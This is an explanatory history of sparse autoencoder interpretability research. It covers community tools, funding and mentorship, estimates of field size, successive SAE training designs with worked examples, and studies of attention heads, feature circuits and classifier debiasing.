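Each new tool in 2023 and 2024 handled part of the work Bloom had done himself. The first came out in October 2023, the same month as Anthropic's paper on its one-layer model. Anthropic had not released the model, so Nanda replicated the paper's work on an open one and published the results as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He included rough training code, two trained SAEs, and a web-based notebook tutorial on how to load an SAE and interpret a latent.

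Nanda trained his SAEs on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model, with 16,384 latents each. Training took about 12 hours on one A6000 GPU and used 2 billion tokens, whose activations would have filled about 16 terabytes if stored. His first few attempts failed because he set the sparsity penalty too high and nearly all the latents died. He listed the measurements that had helped him notice such failures, which probably saved others some time. He also reported that he had not properly kept the decoder's columns at length one, and warned that this bug might have affected his results.

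About 60% of Nanda's latents were active on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and he couldn't interpret them. Six of the first eight latents outside this group seemed interpretable. The rare latents nearly all had the same encoder direction, and an SAE he trained from a different random start had that direction too. A commenter suggested that these latents were dying. A latent that does nothing useful adds least to the loss if it is almost never active. One direction may achieve this best, so all the useless latents would drift towards it. Nanda found this pretty persuasive, although nobody in the discussion had tested it.

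Nanda also found that a typical latent's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical. This bears on whether the two should share weights. He argued that the decoder should point along the feature itself, while the encoder should point in the direction that detects the feature with the least interference from others. These directions differ whenever features overlap.

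His code was for a model with one layer. In December 2023, Marks and Aaron Mueller released `dictionary_learning`, a repository for training SAEs, along with SAEs for all six layers of Pythia-70M, which they had needed to train for another project. A newcomer could now study a model with several layers without writing training code. In the larger of the two sets of SAEs, fewer than a quarter of the latents in each layer were alive, but the SAEs were good enough to start a project with. Marks and Mueller released better ones two months later.

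Different groups' SAEs still weren't compatible with each other's code. During the argument over passage lengths, Bloom loaded one of Marks's SAEs into his own program and got terrible results. Marks was fairly sure that the conversion had corrupted the decoder's offset. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) made such conversions easier to avoid. This code library can load ready-made SAEs for many models, train new ones, and produce a summary page for each latent. Its tutorials cover these tasks, and one teaches SAE training on artificial data.

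Those summary pages, which researchers call dashboards, show the passages that activate a latent and the tokens it makes more likely. Anthropic had published dashboards for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall wrote a version that anyone could use. But Bloom's twelve SAEs have almost 295,000 latents in total, so producing and storing a page for each one was a large job.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia as an online game in which players explained what neurons respond to. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. A few days after Bloom released his SAEs, Lin uploaded more than 3,000 latents from each layer to Neuronpedia, and added the rest later. In March 2024, Neuronpedia announced that it had dropped the game to concentrate on SAEs, with Lin working full-time and Bloom advising. By then the site had more than 600,000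 dashboards.

Visitors to Neuronpedia could type in their own text and see whether a latent became active, which is a better test than reading only the passages that activate it most. They could also bookmark latents, collect them in lists and comment on them. GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the latents, which were "not currently amazing", according to the announcement. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes free tools for exploring SAEs "with no setup and no GPU".

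These early SAEs were all for small models that can do little of what interests safety researchers. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July and published the paper in August. Its SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models that can hold a conversation and write code. The paper reports more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Training the SAEs took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, whereas Bloom had worked with 1.5 gigabytes at a time.

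No independent researcher could have paid to train the SAEs that Google DeepMind released as Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind hoped the wider community would use them to study more complex behaviour, such as step-by-step reasoning, and to work on practical problems such as false statements and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai then released Llama Scope, a set of SAEs with millions of latents for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Neuronpedia came to host both sets, along with SAEs from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and individual researchers such as Andy Arditi and David Chanin.

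Ready-made SAEs let a newcomer spend the first week on a research question instead of dealing with dead latents. But many projects came to depend on the same few sets, so a flaw in one set, such as the 128-token limit, could affect every project that used it. People who had never trained an SAE might not think to check for such a flaw.

### Mentors and money

Besides free tools, beginners needed income and guidance on which questions were worth studying. MATS helped with both. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in Bloom's round and received a stipend of $30 an hour.

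Nanda's scholars started with a month of remote training that ended in a short research project. MATS used this project to help decide who could stay for the main phase in Berkeley. Applicants had to produce results within days, and SAEs suited this because a small experiment on GPT-2 could be ready in an afternoon. Neuronpedia's founders recommended MATS or ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, to people who wanted to learn to work on SAEs.

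Several funders paid for the shared tools. Bloom thanked Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly. Neuronpedia had a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund.

Manifund publishes donors' reasoning, which shows how one of these decisions came about. In 2024, Tom McGrath, a former interpretability researcher at DeepMind, asked for $10,000 in his proposal *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. He planned to work with Bloom to compare the available training methods, write up which worked best, and use the methods to train SAEs for GPT-2 small and then for models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the money would go on computing, and he was paying his own living costs. He thought that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that he couldn't reproduce the large laboratories' results.

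McGrath raised $4,025, including $4,000 from Nanda, who had encouraged him to apply. Nanda wrote that researchers kept proposing new ways to train SAEs, with very different levels of rigour, but few people tried to replicate them or find out how they worked together. He thought a careful comparison would help everyone in the field. He also thought well of McGrath's earlier papers and of Bloom's experience with SAEs.

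Nanda had reservations too. He didn't give the full amount, mainly because McGrath might duplicate the work of Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind, which was looking into some of the same training questions and hoped to release SAEs at some point. This worry was reasonable, because Gemma Scope soon provided SAEs for models of about the sizes McGrath had in mind. Nanda was also unsure how good an engineer McGrath was.

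Nanda declared his conflicts of interest. He had overlapped with McGrath at DeepMind without working with him directly, Bloom was still in his MATS extension programme, and his scholars would benefit from better public SAEs. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant but was surprised that McGrath had not asked for a salary, and Nanda said he would be happy to pay one.

Even a small grant could pay for a lot of training on a small model. At Bloom's price of about 50 cents an hour for an A6000, $4,000 pays for 8,000 hours, enough to train more than 2,500 SAEs like his. The same money would train far fewer on a model with 8 billion parameters.

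Nanda was involved in nearly every stage of a newcomer's path. He wrote the first public replication, mentored Bloom and many others, funded McGrath, and helped make Gemma Scope. It was easier for people to start because one well-connected researcher could provide code, a project and money. But many newcomers also depended on his view of which research was promising, and he later changed both that view and his advice to applicants.

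### How many people took part

There is no census of SAE researchers. The available figures count different things at different times, so they cannot be joined into one series.

In April 2024, Anthropic guessed that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its own team had 17 of them, after hiring 10 people in 2023. The estimate includes people who never used SAEs. It probably leaves out most newcomers, such as students, MATS scholars and independent researchers with short grants, because it counts only full-time positions.

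MATS counted newcomers but did not say how many of their projects used SAEs. Interpretability was clearly popular with its scholars and mentors. According to MATS, a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability, though most of that work took place before the SAE papers of September and October. After the following winter's round, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

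The 2025 edition of the shallow review of technical AI safety, a regularly updated guide to who is working on what, estimates in its *Sparse Coding* entry that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on SAEs and closely related methods. The entry doesn't include a method for the estimate. It also names established researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the estimate is not a count of newcomers.

Comparing this estimate with Anthropic's 50 positions doesn't show that the field at least kept its size, or doubled, because Anthropic was counting jobs in a broader field, while the review was estimating working time in a narrower one. The real growth could be larger or smaller than the difference between the two numbers.

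The review's list of papers and posts is more informative, with 43 entries by about 160 different authors. That is more than the estimate of full-time equivalents, as you'd expect if many of them spent only part of the year on SAEs. Nanda is an author of 12 entries, which fits his role in bringing people into the field. The list is selective, however, and includes some work on rival methods.

For publications, the most recent count is the October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. They collected 199 records, merged five pairs that were versions of the same work, and so had 194 candidate studies. After checking each one's scope and source, they kept 138. By year, these break down as follows:

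| Year | Studies included |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| 2025 | 53 |
| 2026, to October | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a growth curve, although they seem to show steep growth that continued after the disappointments of 2025. They date each study by the version they cite, so a preprint from 2024 that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. This moves early work into later years. They also searched mainly for publications from 2024 onwards, which helps explain why they found only one study from 2023, and they covered only work related to language.

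The survey probably also misses much of what newcomers wrote. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched scholarly databases and conference proceedings, but Nanda, Marks and Bloom all announced their early SAEs in forum posts. A scholar who spent three months on SAEs and wrote up the results on LessWrong might never be counted, and one who later turned that work into a conference paper would be counted a year or more after doing it.

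SAE research in 2025 probably took the equivalent of several dozen to a hundred people working full time, spread over at least 150 people. It is much harder to estimate how many of them were new, because neither the review nor the survey records when an author entered the field. There is also no published count of people who trained an SAE or two, wrote nothing, and moved on.

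## New ways to train sparse autoencoders

The standard loss leaves an SAE with several faults, and from early 2024 researchers tried to fix them one at a time. Some fixes came from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others came from newcomers, for whom a new encoder or loss was a manageable project because it required only a small change to public code and could be tested against the previous design with a few runs on a small model.

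### Latents that read too low

The penalty in the standard loss is a sum of latent values. It switches off latents that shouldn't be active, but it also lowers the values of those that should. To see by how much, take one latent whose decoder column has length one, and suppose its feature is present with true strength a. If the latent has the value z, then

loss = (a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. With a true strength of 2 and λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 1.8. The correct value would give a loss of 0.80, all from the penalty, while 1.8 gives 0.76 (0.72 from the penalty and 0.04 from the error), so training converges to the wrong value. Every active latent is too low by the same 0.2. That is 10% of a strength of 2 but 40% of a strength of 0.5, and a feature weaker than 0.2 is set to zero.

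Anthropic first tried to fix shrinkage by replacing the penalty λz with (A/B)·tanh(Bz). The new penalty has a similar slope when z is near zero but flattens out for large z, so it puts little pressure on strongly active latents to shrink. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that the new SAEs recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and the team gave up on the idea after failing to correct this.

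Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey kept the penalty during training, then tuned some of the SAE's weights without it. This can restore the values, but it can't undo any damage the penalty did to the directions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included Neel Nanda, therefore changed the encoder.

Their design, the Gated SAE, splits the encoder's work in two. One half decides which latents are active, and the other estimates their values:

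z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is 1 for each latent whose gate score is positive and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it no longer shrinks the values. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the two matrices share their directions, with each row of W_mag equal to the matching row of W_gate times a learned number.

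The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so it provides no gradient for training. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures the error when the positive gate scores alone are used to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Running the decoder twice adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step, so the standard SAEs had 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. At many places in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

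Correcting the values accounted for only a small part of this gain. When the team froze the directions of a finished standard SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained, apparently because the old penalty had made the directions worse too. The evidence that Gated latents are easier to understand was weaker. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from scored the Gated ones 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.26.

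Three months later, much of the same team published a simpler encoder. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold θ. If s is the encoder's score for a latent, then

z = s if s > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

The JumpReLU function sets a latent to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose a latent scores 2 when its feature is present and 0.3 from interference when it isn't. ReLU keeps the 0.3. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would remove it, but would also reduce the 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. A Gated encoder with shared weights is mathematically equivalent, so the real difference is in the loss. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their values.

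The count of active latents has no useful gradient on a single token, but its average over many tokens changes smoothly with a latent's threshold θ. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off on tokens where its score was just above the threshold. This reduces the penalty by λ for each of those tokens but usually increases reconstruction error. The training method estimates this tradeoff from scores within a narrow window around θ and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

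On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as Gated and TopK SAEs at the same L0, and five raters found all three about equally interpretable. The paper calls the design only "a mild improvement". A few latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Anthropic had met the same problem with its own penalty. These latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 (fewer than 80), but Google DeepMind later tried to remove them with an extra penalty. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, so many newcomers worked with it without having chosen it.

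Glen Taggart had posted a similar encoder, ProLU, on the AI Alignment Forum in parallel with the Gated work. He trained the threshold by a different rule. In OpenAI's tests, ProLU reconstructed activations less accurately than Gated and TopK SAEs.

OpenAI's own answer was to drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived a design that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published in 2013:

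z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, so training no longer rewards small values. To check the effect, the team held fixed which latents were active on each token and searched for the values that would reconstruct the activation best. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in standard SAEs, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs.

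TopK also saves work because researchers can set L0 directly by choosing k. With the other designs, they have to train several SAEs with different values of λ to find one with the L0 they want.

### Latents that never fire

Dead latents had troubled SAE researchers since the first experiments on artificial data. If a latent's score is negative on every token, ReLU sets it to zero and passes back no gradient, so training can't revive it. In the OpenAI tests, up to 90% of latents died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it.

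In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation for why Nanda's rarely active latents shared an encoder direction. These latents had never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one did fire, training pushed its weights towards zero. The weights that remained were on neurons that are weakly active across all text. Because the encoder first subtracted a constant offset, those neurons gave it a steady input, and weights of the opposite sign acted as an extra negative bias that kept the latent off. On this account, the latents shared a direction because a penalty had killed them before they learned anything. The team confirmed some implications of the explanation on larger models.

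Anthropic first addressed dead latents in 2023 with resampling, which gives them new weights at intervals during training. It then introduced ghost gradients, the extra loss term that Joseph Bloom's code implemented incorrectly. This term trains dead latents to predict the part of the activation that the live ones did not reconstruct.

Anthropic's version also had a bug, which made its code treat every latent as dead for the first part of training. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers admitted that they didn't understand well when or why ghost gradients helped. The technique had greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones.

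By April 2024 Anthropic had stopped using both remedies, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dying. It had made several changes at once, not all of which it had tested separately. The penalty now started at zero and rose over the first 5% of training steps. Each latent's encoder row started parallel to its decoder column. The penalty multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder column, so the columns no longer had to stay at length one. The recipe worked without trouble for dictionaries of several million latents, but in the 34-million-latent dictionary Anthropic described a month later, 65% were dead.

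Gao and colleagues used the same starting directions and added an auxiliary loss, which they describe as similar to ghost gradients. It works like this:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens.
2. On each token, calculate the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and let the decoder turn their scores into an estimate ê of that error.
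4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small number such as 1/32, to the main loss.

The auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to supply what the live ones miss, until some of them score high enough to be chosen normally. This adds about 10% to the computation. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest dictionary were dead, far below Anthropic's 65%, but the two companies used different language models and encoders, so the auxiliary loss may not explain the whole difference. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the same loss, adapted to latents spread over many layers.

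Lab staff developed the remedies for dead latents, while newcomers mainly contributed observations. The problem of dead latents is worst in very wide dictionaries, which few outsiders could afford to train.

### A fixed budget for every token

TopK uses exactly k latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method, said it was probably not optimal, and suggested fixing the average number of latents per token instead.

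Three people did so within six months, with support from MATS: Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher; Patrick Leask, at Durham University; and Nanda, their link to a large laboratory. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) pools the budget across a batch of n tokens, so the encoder keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch, however many come from each token.

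Suppose a batch has three tokens and k is 2, so there are six places to fill.

| Token | Three highest scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| C | 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 |

TopK keeps the 0.2 in token A but omits the 1.8 in token C, where larger scores fill the available places. If the latents' directions are at right angles and the scores are accurate, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the omitted scores. This error is 3.34 for TopK and 0.14 for BatchTopK, with six active latents in both cases.

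After training, a fixed threshold for all latents replaces this rule, because otherwise a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the lowest surviving score in each batch (0.9 in the example), averaged over many batches. A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE whose latents share a single θ.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It activated one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with very few on the marker at the start of every text, which carries little information. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were closer to the original activations than JumpReLU's, but they damaged the model's predictions less only at the smallest budget, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand the latents, but they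 expected little change from TopK because the two designs are so similar.

BatchTopK's convenience may have mattered more than its accuracy, since users can set the average number of active latents per token (L0) directly without forcing every token to have the same number. Researchers were still using it two years later, including for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of latents that stay active over a stretch of text.

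### General latents lost in wide dictionaries

General latents often get worse as a dictionary gets wider, though ideally a wider dictionary would keep them and add more specific ones. Noa Nabeshima, Bussmann and two others trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent for that name did so instead. Training encourages this effect, called feature absorption, because the loss is lower when "Lily" activates one latent than when it activates one for "female" and another for the name.

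The fix that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and ask the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

L = Σₘ ‖x − (b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + α·L_aux

The sum is over several prefix lengths m, and L_aux is OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the five prefix lengths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full 65,536 latents.

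Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later. If the general latent doesn't fire on "Lily", the full dictionary still reconstructs the activation, but the first prefix loses the information that the word is female, and its term in the loss goes up. Training therefore keeps the general latent firing on "Lily". The first latents also have to cover as much text as possible with few entries, which pushes them towards broad concepts.

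In a test of latents for the first letter of a word, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, with an average of 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. In tests from SAEBench, Matryoshka latents were better for removing one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on nearly every measure, while other designs often got worse.

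The drawbacks were fairly small. At the same L0, the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Automated interpretation scores were about the same as for BatchTopK. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tried the latents on practical interpretability work or studied how well people understand them.

Later work suggests that the benefit is real but limited. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same useful latents. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), single-latent probes were 76.7% accurate with BatchTopK and 77.2% with Matryoshka. Those SAEs had a target L0 of 400, though, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues saw their largest probing advantage when few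 latents were active, so the results don't conflict.

Matryoshka SAEs are the strongest example of newcomers playing a central part in fixing a problem with SAE training. Bussmann and Nabeshima shared first authorship, and a coin toss decided whose name came first. Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support funded the work. The paper's appendix gives the whole loss calculation in about 20 lines of code.

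### Cheaper training and a different target

None of these designs greatly reduces the compute a wide dictionary needs, because the encoder still scores every latent on every token and then discards nearly all of the scores. Gao and colleagues hoped that someone would borrow a solution from language models, some of which contain many separate "experts" and use only a few for each token.

Four months later, Anish Mudide, who had taken part in MATS, published such a design with four co-authors in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A Switch SAE consists of many small SAEs and a router that picks one of them to handle each activation. If 32,768 latents are divided among 32 small SAEs, the encoder computes 32 scores for the router and 1,024 for the chosen SAE, instead of 32,768. For the same training compute, Switch SAEs gave a substantially better balance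 of reconstruction and sparsity than other designs, and their latents were about as interpretable. One drawback is that two of the small SAEs may learn the same latent, because each has its own dictionary.

Leask, Nanda and Noura Al Moubayed went further in 2025 with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which has no trained encoder or decoder. Its dictionary consists of activations taken from the language model itself. For each new activation, a search procedure finds the dictionary entry that accounts for the largest part of it, subtracts that part, and repeats the search on the remainder. If too much is left over at the end, the method adds the activation to the dictionary. Building a dictionary this way takes far less data and time than training an SAE, but the reconstructions are usually less accurate, and the search has to run again every time someone uses the dictionary.

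Transcoders change what the network has to predict. An SAE receives an activation and returns a copy of it. It can show which concepts are present before and after a component of the model, but not how the component got from one to the other. A transcoder receives the component's input x and has to predict its output y:

L = ‖y − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + sparsity penalty

In a transcoder, a latent's encoder row shows what it responds to in the input, and its decoder column shows what it adds to the output. Researchers can trace a computation by following these weights from layer to layer, as Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda did in 2024. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a version in which a latent in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers, with a single limit on the number of active latents across all layers.

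### Better curves and wrong features

Most of these papers support their new design with a graph of reconstruction accuracy against L0, in which the new design's curve lies above the old one's. A higher curve doesn't show that the latents are more useful, as several of the researchers acknowledged. Anthropic wrote that its April 2024 changes were aimed at lowering the loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well even their interpretability ratings tracked what makes an SAE useful.

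Anthropic's failed tanh penalty had already shown that the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. Reviving dead latents is a clearer gain, because a latent that never fires is useless and a revived one might become useful.

Some teams measured more than the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification tasks and looked for the single latent that did best on each. TopK generally beat the standard SAE, and both did much better than single dimensions of the residual stream. The Matryoshka paper accepted slightly worse reconstruction at a given sparsity in exchange for latents without gaps in what they cover. But these tests mostly compare SAEs with other SAEs, so they can't establish that any SAE is worth training.

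Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features and mixes together ones that should be separate. This would be a deeper problem with the graphs, because researchers who plot a curve over many values of L0 are treating the choice of value as a matter of preference.

When k is too low, a TopK SAE can learn latents that mix features. Suppose two features of strength 1 have directions at right angles. Each appears alone on 40% of tokens, and both appear on the remaining 20%, for an average of 1.2 features per token. With the correct directions, a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1 reconstructs the single features perfectly but leaves one out whenever both are present. This gives a squared error of 1 on a fifth of the tokens, or 0.20 on average. If the first latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards the second feature, it does slightly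 worse on its own feature but much better on the pair, and the average error falls to about 0.12. Training therefore favours the mixed latent. With k = 2, mixing would no longer reduce the error, because the correct directions would reconstruct every token exactly.

Letting too many latents fire at once can also make an SAE find fewer features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE found 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Another method, which sets targets for how often latents fire, found all of them when its targets covered the true frequencies but only 3.9% when they didn't.

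Real models may have a best value of k too. On GPT-2 small, scores on OpenAI's 61 tasks rose and then fell as k increased. But those tasks cover only concepts that someone had already labelled, and the best k for them might not be the best for everything else the model represents. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model on an average token.

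## What newcomers found inside language models

Other newcomers used SAEs to study how models work, without trying to improve the method. Some of these studies showed more about SAEs than about the models. A latent may reflect how researchers trained the SAE rather than anything the model does, so findings about a model are most convincing when an experiment without the SAE gives the same result.

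### Attention heads with several jobs

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and usually a part made of neurons, which processes each token on its own. Attention consists of several parallel heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an SAE on the attention output of every layer to find out what each attention head does. Kissane and Krzyzanowski were independent researchers. Neel Nanda suggested the project, and MATS supported part of the work.

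They placed the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end before training. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so the combined activation has 768, and so does each latent's decoder column. You can cut that column back into 12 slices, one per head, and calculate head k's share of the latent from the lengths of the slices:

hₖ = ‖dₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

If one head's slice has length 0.8, another's has length 0.6 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 57%.

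Krzyzanowski read the ten latents with the largest shares for each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Ten latents are a small sample, though, and the SAE may have learned some misleading ones. The team therefore checked head 2 of layer 10, whose latents suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. They wrote test passages for each job and switched off the layer's heads one at a time. Switching off head 2 hurt performance the most on both jobs. This confirms the finding for that head, but the 90% figure still depends on reading latents.

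The SAEs also helped with an older puzzle about why models have many induction heads that seem redundant. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has now reached "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B". GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The latents of one, head 5.1, mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had been repeated.

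Kissane and colleagues tested whether heads 5.1 and 5.5 behave differently by giving the model random repeated tokens and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that should come next. For head 5.1, this score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeated stretch got longer. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 on short repeats. They then took long repeats from real text and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. The score for head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The two heads therefore do different jobs, and because these tests did not use the SAE, the conclusion does not depend on it.

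Their third result concerns indirect object identification, a task Cunningham and colleagues had also used. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then repeats John's name as the giver of something, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had worked out which heads take part and knew that some pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues set the latents of the layer 5 SAE to zero one at a time and found three that clearly mattered for choosing the right name. All three responded to a repeated name that had earlier come just before or just after "and".

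To test this explanation, they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept the name on the same side of "and". They then fed the attention outputs from the altered sentence into the original one. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on which side of "and" the name was on. Keith Wynroe had independently made related observations.

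Most of this work was on GPT-2 small, and it explains what the heads copy better than how they choose where to look.

### Circuits made of latents

A behaviour usually depends on several layers, so researchers also wanted to trace it from latent to latent through a whole model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tried it on Pythia-70M, using SAEs for the attention outputs, neuron outputs and residual stream of every layer. Can Rager was an independent researcher with a grant through Manifund.

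They began by writing each activation as

x = W_dec z + b_dec + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. With the error included, the two sides are exactly equal, so the researchers could treat the latents and the error as parts of the model without changing its output. They could then measure the effect of each part, including the parts that the SAE had failed to explain.

To find the parts that matter for choosing a verb, for example, take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers" and let m = log P(are) − log P(is). The effect of a latent is the change in m when you run the model on "The teacher" but give that latent the value it has on "The teachers". A separate run for every latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect:

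effect ≈ (slope of m as the latent changes) × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")

If the latent goes from 0 to 3 and m rises by 0.2 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent and error term at once. The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line. This worked badly in the earliest layers, so the researchers used the slopes at ten points between the two values. They kept the latents and error terms with large effects, then estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

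On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, each error term counts as one part even though it is a vector of 512 numbers, which makes the circuits look smaller than they are. Removing the error terms for the residual stream made the circuits perform much worse, so much of the computation ran through parts that nobody had interpreted.

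They also interpreted one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the clause between the subject and the verb and carried the information about the subject to the end of that clause. This is a plausible way to solve the task, but they had limited the circuit to 86 parts to keep it readable, and those parts accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Anthropic's circuit tracing later took a similar approach to a much larger model.

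### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. They wanted it to work on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, without using any labels from that set.

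Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. There were 67.
2. Read each one and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as latents that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If you like, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those latents still off.

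After all four steps, the classifier identified the profession in 93.1% of the balanced biographies, up from 61.9%. Its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 52.0%, close to guessing. The same procedure didn't work with neurons because hardly any of them could be interpreted.

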